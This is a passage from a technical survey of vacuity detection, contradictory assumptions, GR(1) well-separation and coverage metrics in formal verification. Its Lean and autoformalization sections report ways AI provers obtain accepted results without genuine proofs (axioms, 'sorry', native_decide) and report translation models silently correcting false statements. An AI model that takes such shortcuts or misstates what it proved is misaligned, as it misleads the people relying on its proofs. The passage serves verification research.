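Fisman and colleagues proved that two definitions of inherent vacuity are equivalent. The first requires the same subformula ψ to be idle in every system. The second requires only that every system that satisfies φ does so vacuously, perhaps because of a different subformula each time. To see why they are equivalent, suppose that no subformula is idle in every system. Then for each subformula there is a system that satisfies φ and in which that subformula matters. Placing these systems side by side gives one system with several starting states. This system satisfies φ, and every subformula matters in it, so it does not satisfy φ vacuously.

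The test's computational complexity is no higher than that of checking whether any system can satisfy the specification. As evidence that the test would find inherent vacuity in practice, Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas. In one set of 17 formulas, nine were redundant, and redundancy is a simple kind of inherent vacuity.

A redundant specification is not always a mistake, though. For example,

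G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

is equivalent to G F grant, which requires grants to keep coming forever, because the system is always either busy or not. Different people may have written the two halves, and they may want to keep them separate in order to give the busy case a deadline later. It is still useful for them to learn that the current version treats both cases alike.

Fisman and colleagues also considered a variant that looks for weak specifications by checking whether some system could satisfy the strengthened formula, even if that formula is not equivalent to the original. In G(req → F(grant1 ∨ grant2)), replacing "grant2" with "false" leaves a requirement that a system can still meet. The original formula therefore allows a system that never gives the second kind of grant, and only the specification's author can judge whether that is acceptable.

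### When the alarm is false

Suppose a queue must raise an error after an overflow: G(overflow → X error). The designer has added flow control that stops the sender before the queue is full, so the queue never overflows. Replacing "error" with "false" gives G ¬overflow, which is also true of this design, so the formula is vacuous. But the design is correct, and the formula is a sensible precaution in case someone changes the flow control.

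The specification is vacuous under the formula, structure, trace and robust definitions, which give the same result here because "error" occurs only once. If the author writes it as G(overflow triggers error), it is not regularly vacuous, because the pattern "overflow" affects the result. Replacing it with a pattern that matches every stretch would require an error at every step, which is false of this queue. But "error" still doesn't affect the result, so a tool that also tests ordinary subformulas reports the specification as vacuous. The formula is not inherently vacuous either, because other queues do overflow, and in some of them both signals affect the result. An engineer who also runs the inherent check therefore knows to look for the cause in the design or in the model of its environment.

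Real faults can produce the same pair of results. Flaisher describes a power-management controller at Intel for which several formulas about state transitions passed vacuously. In one case, a design bug prevented the condition for the transition from ever occurring. In another, an engineer had written an assumption that the next state was s_j or s_k, but the tool treated "or" as a bitwise operation on the two state codes. Because the code for s_j was 111, the result was always s_j, and the controller could not move to s_k.

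In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a proposal by Chechik and colleagues to report only formulas that the environment alone makes true. This would suppress the alarm about the queue, whose flow control is part of the design, but also the alarm about Intel's design bug. Ben-David and Kupferman object that some real vacuities do not come from the environment, and they propose ranking the alarms instead.

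Their ranking uses the probability that the altered formula would be true of a random run, in which each signal is on or off with equal probability at every step. Alarms with a lower probability are more urgent. For example, G(car → F green), which requires that a waiting car eventually get a green light, has two natural alterations, G ¬car and G F green. G ¬car has probability 0, because a random run will eventually include a car, and G F green has probability 1. If G ¬car is true of the model, no car ever arrives, and the engineer should look at this first. If G F green is true, the light probably just turns green at regular intervals, whether or not there are cars. The original formula is still worth keeping, because engineers may apply it to other traffic lights.

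Computing these probabilities exactly is as hard as LTL model checking, so Ben-David and Kupferman offer a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. It gives G(p ∨ ¬p) probability 0, although the formula is always true. They welcome this kind of error because such an odd formula deserves a look anyway. For the queue, however, the ranking would put a harmless alarm at the top of the list, because G ¬overflow has probability 0.

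An engineer has to settle such cases by asking whether the altered formula is something the design was supposed to guarantee. This is easier if the tool prints that formula readably. Flaisher recommends testing large subformulas first, because replacing a small signal deep inside a formula can leave a result that is hard to interpret. "The queue never overflows" is recognizably a goal of the flow control, and the engineer can add it to the specification as a separate requirement. "No request ever arrives" is unlikely to be a goal. If the answer is unclear, the engineer can remove the flow control from the model and check whether an overflow becomes possible, then put it back and do the same with each assumption about the sender. If an overflow becomes possible only when one of those assumptions is removed, the formula's vacuity depends on that assumption, and someone has to check whether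 real senders satisfy it.

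## Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Some assumptions are worse than the one about the queue's sender because no possible sender could satisfy them. The model checker then has no runs to examine, so it accepts any formula about the queue. Similarly, any program satisfies a contract whose preconditions contradict each other, even if the postcondition is correct.

Suppose a function copies a message of n bytes into a buffer of eight 8-byte words, the last of which holds a checksum. The postcondition requires every byte of the message to appear in the buffer in the right order. The preconditions are

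n > 0, n is a multiple of 8, and n < 8.

Each of the three conditions looks reasonable by itself. The message has to be shorter than eight words (64 bytes), but the author wrote the limit in words, and n counts bytes. No value of n satisfies all three conditions, so a verifier accepts a function that copies nothing.

### Three ways to look for a contradiction

The most direct check is to give only the preconditions to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here the solver reports that no value of n satisfies them. If the author corrects the limit to n < 64, the solver returns a value such as n = 8.

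In a smoke test, the engineer inserts "assert false" directly after the preconditions and runs the deductive verifier. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, because "false" follows only from contradictory assumptions. Boogie, the verification engine that Dafny has long used, has an option that inserts these statements automatically.

The smoke test also works at later points in a program. Suppose the copying function calls a library routine whose code is unavailable to the verifier, and the routine's contract specifies a result that is both greater and less than n. The preconditions can now be satisfied, but everything after the call verifies, including an "assert false" placed there to expose the problem. But some proofs of "false" are harmless. If the function has a branch for empty messages, the verifier can prove "false" inside it because the branch is unreachable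 when n > 0, and the programmer may have kept it as a precaution.

Hardware engineers restrict a circuit's inputs with environment constraints. They look for contradictions among these constraints with cover properties, which search for a run that meets a given condition and also expose antecedent failure. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a register that stores one signal if inputs a and b are both on, and another signal otherwise. If an over-strict constraint keeps a and b from being on together, a cover property for "a and b" fails, and the engineer learns that the constraint excludes this case. A simpler cover property searches for any run at all. If it fails, the constraints contradict each other.

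All three checks can run out of time, and the results then differ in how easily someone can misread them.

| Check | Shows a contradiction | Rules one out | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a solver for an input | the solver proves that there is none | the solver prints an input | an input may or may not exist |
| Smoke test | the verifier proves "false" | the solver finds values that satisfy the assumptions | same as above, but "could not prove false" looks like a pass |
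| Cover property | the model checker proves that no run reaches the state | the model checker prints a run | the state may be unreachable, or deeper than the search went |

The last case is common with large buffers. A queue with 64 places that accepts one item per step needs at least 64 steps to fill, so a search limited to 50 steps will not find a full queue, whatever the constraints are. Pothireddypalli and colleagues likewise say that a line of a circuit may stay uncovered because the constraints are too strict or the search is too shallow.

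When a search for an input that satisfies the preconditions times out, it often helps to try a specific input instead. The author usually knows at least one ordinary input, such as a 16-byte message, and evaluating the preconditions on it takes only a small calculation. If one of them is false for that input, the author knows which one to fix.

### One satisfying input is not enough

Suppose the author had written n < 16 instead of n < 8. The solver finds n = 8, so the smoke test cannot prove "false". But the contract covers only the shortest of the seven message lengths that fit in the buffer, which range from 8 to 56 bytes. A function that copies the first eight bytes and ignores the rest satisfies the contract.

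Real verification projects contain faults of both kinds. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,005 verification tasks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Most of these tasks center on a harness, a short piece of code that creates arbitrary inputs, restricts them with "assume" statements, calls a function and asserts something about the result. About 63% of the tasks restrict their inputs. The study found specification errors in 35 harnesses. Eight had a wrong input restriction, and three more had a contradictory or ineffective condition that left assertions unreachable or vacuous.

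One of the errors is in x86_64, a Rust library for working with processor hardware. The function under test should panic (stop with an error) for certain addresses and work normally for the rest. The harness computes

p = (address ≠ A or address ≠ B),

where A and B are different, and assumes that p equals a setting called panic_mode. Every address differs from at least one of A and B, so p is always true. When panic_mode is false, the harness excludes every address, and the proof of normal behavior covers nothing. When panic_mode is true, the harness excludes no address. A check for satisfiable assumptions therefore succeeds in one mode and fails in the other, so an engineer has to run it in both. The harnesses with this kind of error all verified successfully.

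Eleven faulty restrictions in 2,005 tasks is a low rate, but the true number is probably higher. A language model flagged suspicious specifications and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the count leaves out any that the model missed. Most of the harnesses were also written by people and short, with a median length of seven lines.

Checking that the assumptions allow each of several important inputs is a better test than checking that they allow some input. For the copying function, these inputs could be the shortest message, the longest one and one in between. For a queue, there could be a cover property for each of the empty, half-full and full states. These cases have to come from the informal requirement, because the preconditions may be wrong.

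### Statements accepted without proof

A contradictory precondition at least causes an error when verified code calls the function, because no caller can satisfy it. A contradictory "assume" statement inside the function causes no such error, because the verifier treats it as true from that point on and doesn't require callers to prove it. Programmers use "assume" statements to postpone a difficult step or to describe code the verifier can't check, and some remain in the finished proof.

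An axiom is an assumption that applies everywhere. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a scheduler finishes its work, and adds an axiom that moving to the next task always reduces the number of tasks left:

for every task t, left(next(t)) < left(t).

Here "left" is a non-negative integer, and the programmer forgot to exempt the last task. As soon as any task exists, the axiom is contradictory, because a count cannot go down forever without passing zero. A smoke test may miss this, because proving "false" for an unspecified task needs induction, which automatic verifiers seldom attempt by themselves. But if the program later mentions a task with three tasks left, the solver can apply the axiom four times and reach a negative count, and this contradiction can make the later proof worthless.

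Proof assistants have the same loopholes. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or language models write mathematical proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, then checks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, and described several ways to obtain an accepted result without a real proof:

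- An **axiom** stating P lets any prover "prove" P by citing it.
- The placeholder **sorry** stands in for a missing proof. It also makes the unproved statement available to later proofs, which can cite it as a fact.
- The command **native_decide** settles a claim by running compiled code, so the result depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Bugs in the compiled code have led to proofs of "false".

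Their automatic checker found 199 uses of axioms or `sorry` in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which makes these shortcuts much easier to find than a contradiction. *ProofGate* reports such an audit of 635 released proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry` or an added axiom, and eleven used `native_decide`. The "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the benchmark's input statements.

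A clean list of axioms doesn't show that a theorem's own hypotheses can be satisfied. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. It tried to state that N was the smallest period of a sequence W by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But Lean could prove the forbidden property with a routine command. Zero, for example, is a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses were impossible to satisfy, so the theorem had a trivial proof that needed no suspicious axioms.

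### Controllers that make their own assumptions fail

In reactive systems, which keep exchanging signals with an environment, the system can cause even satisfiable assumptions to fail. This matters most in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs the controller from the specification. The program looks for any controller that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and a controller can satisfy this by making the assumptions false.

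Many synthesis tools use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that keeps the computation manageable. The assumptions and guarantees in a GR(1) specification each consist of conditions on the initial state, safety conditions of the form G(…), which must hold at every step, and liveness conditions of the form G F(…), which must hold infinitely often.

The user guide that Tel Aviv University publishes for Spectra, a GR(1) specification language, contains an example about a forklift. Two of its assumptions are:

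- **findStat:** G F atStation. The forklift reaches a station again and again.
- **samePos:** G(stop → (X atStation ↔ atStation)). While the motor is stopped, the forklift neither arrives at a station nor leaves one.

Adding the guarantee G F drop requires the forklift to keep delivering cargo. A forklift that keeps driving can satisfy both assumptions, so a solver finds a satisfying run and a smoke test finds no contradiction. But a controller can also wait until the forklift is between stations and then stop the motor for good. By samePos, the forklift then never reaches a station again, which makes findStat false. Because an assumption is false, the controller satisfies the specification without delivering anything.

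Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built tools to detect this. A specification's assumptions are well-separated if no controller can force the environment to violate them from any reachable state. The check, as Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe it, turns the question into an ordinary synthesis problem:

1. Keep the assumptions, and replace the initial and safety guarantees with "true", so that the controller may do anything.
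2. Replace the liveness guarantees with G F false, which no controller can satisfy.
3. Ask whether a controller can still win from some state that the environment can reach.

This is the smoke test in the form of a game. The guarantee is impossible, so the controller can win only by making an assumption fail. The forklift's controller wins from any state between stations by choosing "stop" at every step. This strategy fails without samePos, because the environment can then put the forklift at a station at any time, and it fails without findStat, because stopping then violates no assumption. The two assumptions therefore form a core, a minimal set that causes the problem, which Spectra's tools highlight in the editor.

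The guide's example has other such strategies. It assumes that dropping cargo makes the cargo sensor detect something at the next step, and that reversing leaves the sensor clear at the next step. If the controller does both at once, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions. This is worse than stopping between stations, because it also frees the controller from its safety guarantees. In Spectra, a controller must obey those guarantees for as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions, so a forklift that has only stopped must still avoid forbidden moves.

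The usual repair is to make an assumption depend on what the controller does. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) assumes that a forklift driving forward with cargo will eventually find a station unless it stops or reverses. Stopping then no longer violates the assumption, so the controller can't satisfy the specification by stopping instead of delivering. That flaw would be hard to find by reading the controller, since the two final versions in the case study had 3,412 and 2,888 states.

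Maoz and Ringert ran their well-separation check on 79 specifications and concluded that the problem was common. A failed check shows only that some controller could prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions, and the synthesized controller may not do so. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert show how to synthesize controllers that never do this, even where they could. Conner and colleagues, who work on robot controllers, treat a failed check as a warning and also inspect each synthesized controller for states from which it can never reach its goal. They found such states in some controllers even though synthesis had succeeded.

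### Impossible hypotheses in AI-written theorems

A Lean theorem lists its variables with their types, then its hypotheses, then its conclusion. The types and hypotheses act like a precondition. Language models now translate a lot of ordinary mathematics into Lean theorems, and a small change in a type can make a hypothesis impossible to satisfy.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took a correct step from a solution, which derived 3ˣ⁺² = 45 from 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x, and made it false by changing 45 to 51. They gave the false step to Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Its Lean statement made x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no x satisfies the assumption 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. For the correct step, the same model had made x a real number.

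*FaithformBench* applies this method on a large scale. It takes 12,784 steps from 1,179 solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and a language model makes a small change to each step so that it becomes false. Each of eight systems translates both versions into Lean. An AI prover then tries to prove each translation and to prove its negation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the system has silently corrected it. If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, the system has introduced an error. A combined score gives a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful:

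½ · (share of correct steps refuted) + ½ · (share of false steps proved) + (share of all inputs with no valid Lean).

The halves appear because correct and false steps each make up half of the inputs. The score is only a lower bound because the prover may fail to prove or disprove a statement, and because a translation can have the right truth value and still be about something else. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

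All four specialized translation models silently corrected many false steps. Goedel had the best combined score of the four, but also the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder of the four datasets. When a simple script made the changes instead of a language model, the share of false steps that Goedel turned into provable theorems rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those datasets. The four general-purpose models silently corrected fewer steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better combined scores than Goedel on every dataset. Their prompt may have helped, since it told them not to correct mathematical errors and included examples of false statements translated as written.

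These rates cover more than impossible hypotheses. In Cornish and colleagues' printed examples, one model restored the right number, and another replaced a claim about the length of a line segment with 12 = 12. In a third, Claude Opus 4.7 took a false equation about a customer's change and added the same equation as a hypothesis. A smoke test would not detect that, because some numbers satisfy the equation. It would detect the theorem about 3ˣ = 5, where the prover's proof began by deriving "false" from the hypotheses.

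In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness on 227 university-level statements from four textbooks. Their main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's statements as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed faithfulness checks by two language models. (Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give earlier figures of 89.5% and 60.5% in *The proof is in the spec*.) Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that Lean accepted but the language models rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, about 24% of the whole set.

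Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points on average, but the share judged faithful rose by only 27 points. Some repairs thus passed Lean's checks without preserving the theorem. One of the agent's faulty statements concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, which should contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses, and the theorem is false. The hypotheses are too weak, so an attempted proof would fail. Zhang and colleagues also found that simpler systems sometimes wrote hypotheses that made theorems vacuous.

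Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each produced statements that the GPT-5.2 judge accepted in 83% of cases without tools, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. Two language models then reviewed the 54 rejected statements. They classified only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to the judge. However, nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and the two newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

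People make these mistakes too. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 statements in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, in which 28% were false and another 27% were unfaithful in other ways. A model that mistranslates a statement also isn't necessarily trying to make its proof easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence of systematic gaming when each model wrote the statement and the proof together.

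Some systems treat an unexpectedly easy proof as a warning. *AIProver* (2026) describes an agent that translates research mathematics into Lean. The agent is instructed to suspect its own statement if Lean's automatic commands prove it unaided, because they can almost never prove a faithful version of a real theorem. This check is less useful for the steps in *FaithformBench*, where a statement such as 2 × 54 = 108 is both faithful and easy to prove. For those steps, a prover can try to derive "false" from the hypotheses alone, before it is given the conclusion.

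## Measuring which parts of a system a specification constrains

A specification can have satisfiable assumptions and no idle clauses and still leave most of a system unconstrained, as in the example of the device with stray acknowledgments. Engineers use coverage metrics to look for such gaps by changing the system instead of the formula. They alter one part of a system that satisfies its specification and run the model checker again. The specification covers that part if it now fails, but if it still holds, that part could be wrong and the proof would still succeed.

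In software testing, coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests execute. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* notes that this measure does not carry over easily to model checking, because a model checker visits every reachable part of a design. Even the specification "true" would therefore reach 100% coverage by this measure.

### Flipping one signal in one state

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, proposed a metric for this purpose at Intel. The engineer picks an observed signal q, such as "ack". For a system M that satisfies φ, let M[s, q] be a copy of M in which q has the opposite value in state s and everything else is the same. Then

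φ covers s with respect to q if M[s, q] does not satisfy φ.

The coverage of a specification is the number of states it covers, for at least one observed signal, divided by the number of states.

A device with five states is small enough to work through by hand. It can stay idle or move to waiting, where "request" is true. From there it always goes through serving, finishing and resting, and then back to idle. "Ack" is true in serving and finishing, so each acknowledgment lasts two steps. The device satisfies all three of these formulas:

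- **Prompt:** AG(request → AX ack). An acknowledgment follows each request at the next step.
- **No strays:** AG((¬request ∧ ¬ack) → AX ¬ack). An acknowledgment can begin only right after a request.
- **Eventual:** AG(request → AF ack). Each request leads to an acknowledgment at some point.

Flipping "ack" in one state at a time gives five altered devices, and the model checker runs each formula on each of them.

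| State in which "ack" is flipped | Prompt | No strays | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle (off → on) | holds | fails | holds |
| waiting (off → on) | holds | fails | holds |
| serving (on → off) | fails | fails | holds |
| finishing (on → off) | holds | holds | holds |
| resting (off → on) | holds | holds | holds |

The prompt formula covers only the serving state, so its coverage is 20%. For example, flipping "ack" in idle makes the device send stray acknowledgments, but the formula still holds. The no-strays formula covers idle and waiting. It also covers serving, because removing the acknowledgment there makes the one in finishing begin without a request just before it. Two formulas together cover a state if either one does, so these two cover three of the five states, or 60%.

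The two states left over point to a specific omission. With "ack" off in finishing, the acknowledgment lasts one step, and with "ack" on in resting, it lasts three. The specification does not fix the length. If the length matters, the engineer can add

AG(request → AX AX(ack ∧ AX ¬ack)),

which covers both states and raises coverage to 100%. If it doesn't matter, 60% is the right score for this specification. A low score can also mean that the system contains something unnecessary, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001), pointed out.

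A list of uncovered states is therefore more useful than a percentage. Chockler and colleagues suggested that a model checker output two runs with each successful proof, the interesting witness from vacuity detection and a run that passes through as many uncovered states as possible. For the prompt formula alone, the second run could stay in idle forever, and an engineer reading it would see that the formula does not constrain the acknowledgment signal there.

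### Which changes to make

The eventual formula has zero coverage, although it is not vacuous. Each of the two acknowledgment states backs up the other, so the formula still holds if either one is turned off. It would fail if both were turned off, but testing every combination of states would take 31 altered devices instead of five, and each additional state would roughly double that number.

Hoskote and colleagues' algorithm handles this case differently from their definition because it requires an altered device to satisfy the formula in the same way as the original. In the original, the required acknowledgment first occurs in the serving state, so the algorithm counts that state as covered. The algorithm takes about as long as an ordinary model-checking run, but it accepts only part of CTL. For example, it doesn't allow "or", or temporal operators in the "if" part of an implication. Chockler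 and colleagues also objected that its result depends on how a formula is written. The algorithm reports every state with an acknowledgment as covered by ack → ack, even though that formula is true of every device.

Their own definitions apply to all of CTL. The definitions separate the system from its environment, so an engineer never flips an input such as "request", whose value the system does not control. In state-based coverage, the engineer flips a signal in a single state. If the signal helps encode the circuit's state, flipping it also redirects the steps that lead there. In logic-based coverage, the engineer fixes a signal at 0, or at 1, everywhere in the circuit. If the specification still holds, the signal is useless for meeting it, which should not happen when the design is correct and the specification is complete.

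The simplest way to compute state-based coverage is to run the model checker once per state, so the time grows with the square of the number of states. Chockler and colleagues' faster algorithm first tries to decide the formula without using the observed signal's value in half of the states. If it succeeds, none of those states is covered. Otherwise it splits that half in two and continues, reusing its earlier work. For a system with a million states, the simple method needs a million runs, while the faster one takes time proportional to about 20 runs on average if the observed signal is equally likely to be on or off in each state.

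A run can visit the same state many times, so the signal can be flipped at every visit or at only one. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues show in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that neither choice is stricter than the other. Suppose a device has one state, in which "ack" is always on. The LTL formula F ack fails if "ack" is off at every visit, but holds if it is off at only one. The formula G ack ∨ G ¬ack, which requires the signal never to change, holds if "ack" is off at every visit, but fails if it is off at only one.

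Flipping the signal at a single visit takes much less computation to check. The engineer adds two Boolean variables to the model. One determines when the checker reads the flipped value, and the other ensures that this happens only once. In a model with 20 state variables, this makes the search at most four times as large, whereas checking a separate copy of the model for each state would take about a million runs.

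### Comparing the system with everything the specification allows

*Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) takes a more demanding approach. It compares the real system with a tableau, a system built from the specification that has every behavior the specification allows. The comparison reveals behavior that the specification allows but the real system never produces, parts of the real system that do not affect whether the specification holds, and different behaviors that the specification does not distinguish.

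The five-state device shows how much stricter this comparison is. The prompt, no-strays and length formulas together give it 100% state coverage, but they also allow a run in which a new request arrives during the resting step. The tableau includes this run. The device doesn't, because it always goes from resting to idle before the next request, so the comparison reports a difference. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the device is for. Perhaps the designer should have allowed back-to-back requests, or perhaps there is no reason for the specification to forbid them even though this device can't receive any.

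Chockler and colleagues considered the approach too strict. A system passes all of Katz and colleagues' criteria only if it is bisimilar to the tableau, so the specification has to describe the system in full detail. Engineers usually want a specification to be more abstract than the design, so that a faster or smaller design can meet it too. The computation needed for the comparison also grows exponentially with the length of the specification, and the method works only for safety formulas about all possible futures.

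### Reading coverage off a proof

Commercial tools offer cheaper metrics that need no altered copies. Suppose a circuit controls a valve and has five parts:

- A **timer** signals when the valve should open.
- **Interlock A** withholds its permission during an alarm.
- **Interlock B** duplicates interlock A, in case one of them breaks.
- A **gate** opens the valve only if the timer and both interlocks allow it.
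- A **display** shows whether the valve is open.

The specification is AG(alarm → ¬open), so the valve must be closed during an alarm.

The cone of influence contains everything that could affect the signals in the formula. A tool finds it by starting from "open" and following the wires backward, without using any proof. Here it contains the gate, the timer and both interlocks. The display only reads the valve's position, so it is outside the cone.

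The proof core contains only the parts that the proof used. To prove this formula, it is enough to know that interlock A withholds permission during an alarm and that the gate then keeps the valve closed. The proof does not need the timer or interlock B.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) showed how to compute such a set from a proof by induction. The model is a list of equations, one for each part. The proof shows that the property is true at the start and that no step can make it false. To prove the second claim, a solver checks the equations together with the statement that some step makes the property false, and finds a contradiction. Current solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these formulas that is already contradictory. The proof does not use the parts whose equations are outside the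 core. The paper's algorithm tries to shrink the set of remaining parts until removing any other part would break the proof. The resulting set is called an inductive validity core.

The valve circuit has two minimal cores, one with interlock A and one with interlock B. The solver determines which one the engineer sees, so a part outside the core in one proof may be inside it in another.

| Part | Cone of influence | Proof core (if the proof uses A) | Changing the part makes the formula fail |
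|---|---|---|---|
| display | no | no | no |
| timer | yes | no | no |
| interlock B | yes | no | no |
| interlock A | yes | yes | no |
| gate | yes | yes | yes |
| **Coverage** | **80%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The three metrics become stricter from left to right. A proof that does not use a part remains valid whatever that part does, so changing the part can't make the formula fail. A part that passes the strictest test is therefore in every proof core. The converse is false because interlock B still keeps the valve closed if interlock A breaks and always gives permission.

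A high cone-of-influence score means little. The cone includes the timer because it is wired to the valve, but the formula would still hold if the timer opened the valve at random moments. The strictest metric gives no credit for either interlock, even though the two together make the valve safe.

Researchers have also applied the idea to programs. *ProofPulse* (2026) describes an interactive tool for Dafny that analyzes which parts of a program its proofs cover. A stricter alternative is to run the verifier again on changed versions of the program, called mutants.

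### Vacuity and coverage as the same experiment

Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, treat vacuity detection and coverage as two uses of one method. In both, the engineer starts with a system M that satisfies φ, makes a small change and checks again:

- **Vacuity:** change the specification to a stricter φ′ and check whether M satisfies φ′.
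- **Coverage:** change the system to M′ and check whether M′ satisfies φ.

In both cases a second success is the warning, because the part that changed made no difference to the result.

Vacuity and coverage checks find different faults. Adding an idle clause to a specification never lowers its coverage, so a specification can have 100% coverage and still be vacuous. Conversely, the prompt formula is not vacuous on the five-state device but covers only one state. The checks overlap when a signal has no effect on whether a formula is true. In that case, the vacuity check reports the signal, and no state is covered with respect to it.

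Kupferman and colleagues' theory also applies to fault tolerance, because a hardware fault is a small change to a system. A fault-tolerant circuit should still satisfy its specification after a fault. If the specification still holds after a change to interlock A, the designer has succeeded, even though a coverage tool would list the change as a gap.

Checking one change can also make it unnecessary to check another. Suppose the engineer alters the five-state device so that "ack" may be either on or off in the resting state. If a formula about all possible futures still holds, it also holds when "ack" is always on in that state, because keeping "ack" on can only remove possible runs.

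### Coverage of hardware assertions written by language models

Several research groups now use coverage to guide language models that write assertions for chips. Usually the model writes a first set, a commercial tool reports which parts of the circuit those assertions don't cover, and the model writes more assertions for those parts.

*LASA* used GPT-4o in this way on eight open-source designs and reported both the cone of influence and the proof core. For an AES encryption circuit, the assertions' cone of influence contained 99.0% of the design, but their proof core contained only 83.6%. Over the eight designs, the figures averaged about 93% and 83%. The system requested more assertions until coverage reached 80%, so the proof-core figures, seven of which are between 80% and 85%, partly reflect that stopping point.

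Pothireddypalli and colleagues compared assertions from three models before and after adding agents that target coverage gaps. They measured line coverage, expression coverage and similar figures from the verification tool. GPT-5 did best overall:

| Design | Properties, before → after | Share proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| error-correction circuit | 23 → 35 | 96% → 80% | 70% → 92% |
| signal filter | 28 → 33 | 54% → 79% | 72% → 81% |
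| bus interface | 38 → 80 | 55% → 42% | 46% → 54% |
| automotive component | 35 → 89 | 62% → 52% | 73% → 79% |
| memory scheduler | 22 → 103 | 45% → 90% | 46% → 68% |

Coverage rose for every design, by 6 to 22 percentage points. But the agents start from an uncovered line of code and write a property for it, which risks copying a bug from the code into the property. For example, one of the printed assertions requires c to equal the previous value of a + b. If a model copies this requirement from the code, and the designer should have written a − b, the assertion will pass and cover the line while requiring the wrong behavior. The agents also receive the written specification, but the coverage score doesn't measure whether they used it.

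*Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax–Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage–Guided Verification* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the written specification instead. Its system, CoverAssert, divides the specification into short statements, matches existing assertions to them and prompts the language model for assertions about the unmatched ones. The researchers added CoverAssert to two existing assertion generators and tested it on four designs. Branch coverage rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, and toggle coverage, which measures signals switching between 0 and 1, rose by 15.7 points.

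The largest design, a cryptographic circuit with 228,287 cells, shows how lenient branch coverage can be. One of the generators wrote 32 assertions for it, and the tool proved 12. Branch coverage was already 76%. After two rounds of feedback, the tool proved 32 of 64 assertions, and coverage was 94%. Thirty-two assertions are unlikely to determine what a circuit of this size computes.

*MicroAssert* (2026) uses the stricter proof-core metric for this kind of loop. It generates assertions for five RISC-V processors, the largest with 20,848 lines of code. After each round, it maps the statements outside the proof core to a graph of the processor's control and data flow to show the model where behavior is missing. It stops when coverage no longer improves.

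### Coverage in everyday software verification

The coverage figures that software projects publish usually measure how much code was executed, which is the older meaning of coverage. Kolyakov and colleagues measured this kind of coverage in their November 2026 study of C and Rust projects that use bounded model checking, which examines runs only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. They obtained line coverage for 1,781 verification tasks, counting only the code that each task could reach. The median was 98%, and 45% of the tasks covered every reachable line. Only 7% covered less than half, and in eight of those tasks the run ended before reaching the assertions.

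Coverage was much lower across whole projects. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the tasks in each covered between 1 and 264 of them, even though running a single line was enough to count a function as covered. Small libraries often came close to full coverage, but the share of functions covered fell steeply with project size (rank correlation −0.85). In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library for small devices, the tasks covered 42% of the functions.

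The 98% also reveals nothing about whether the assertions constrain the code they run. The author of a harness in s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, wanted to check that a high byte and a low byte combine to give the right number. The assertion was

(hi << 8) | lo == *dest.

C evaluates the equality first, so the program compares only the low byte with the result and then combines the outcome of that comparison with the high byte. If the high byte is not zero, the assertion is true whatever the result is. A wrong result can therefore pass even when every line runs and coverage reaches 100%. Altering the function under test and checking again would expose the fault. Of the study's 35 faulty harnesses, 34 completed verification successfully.

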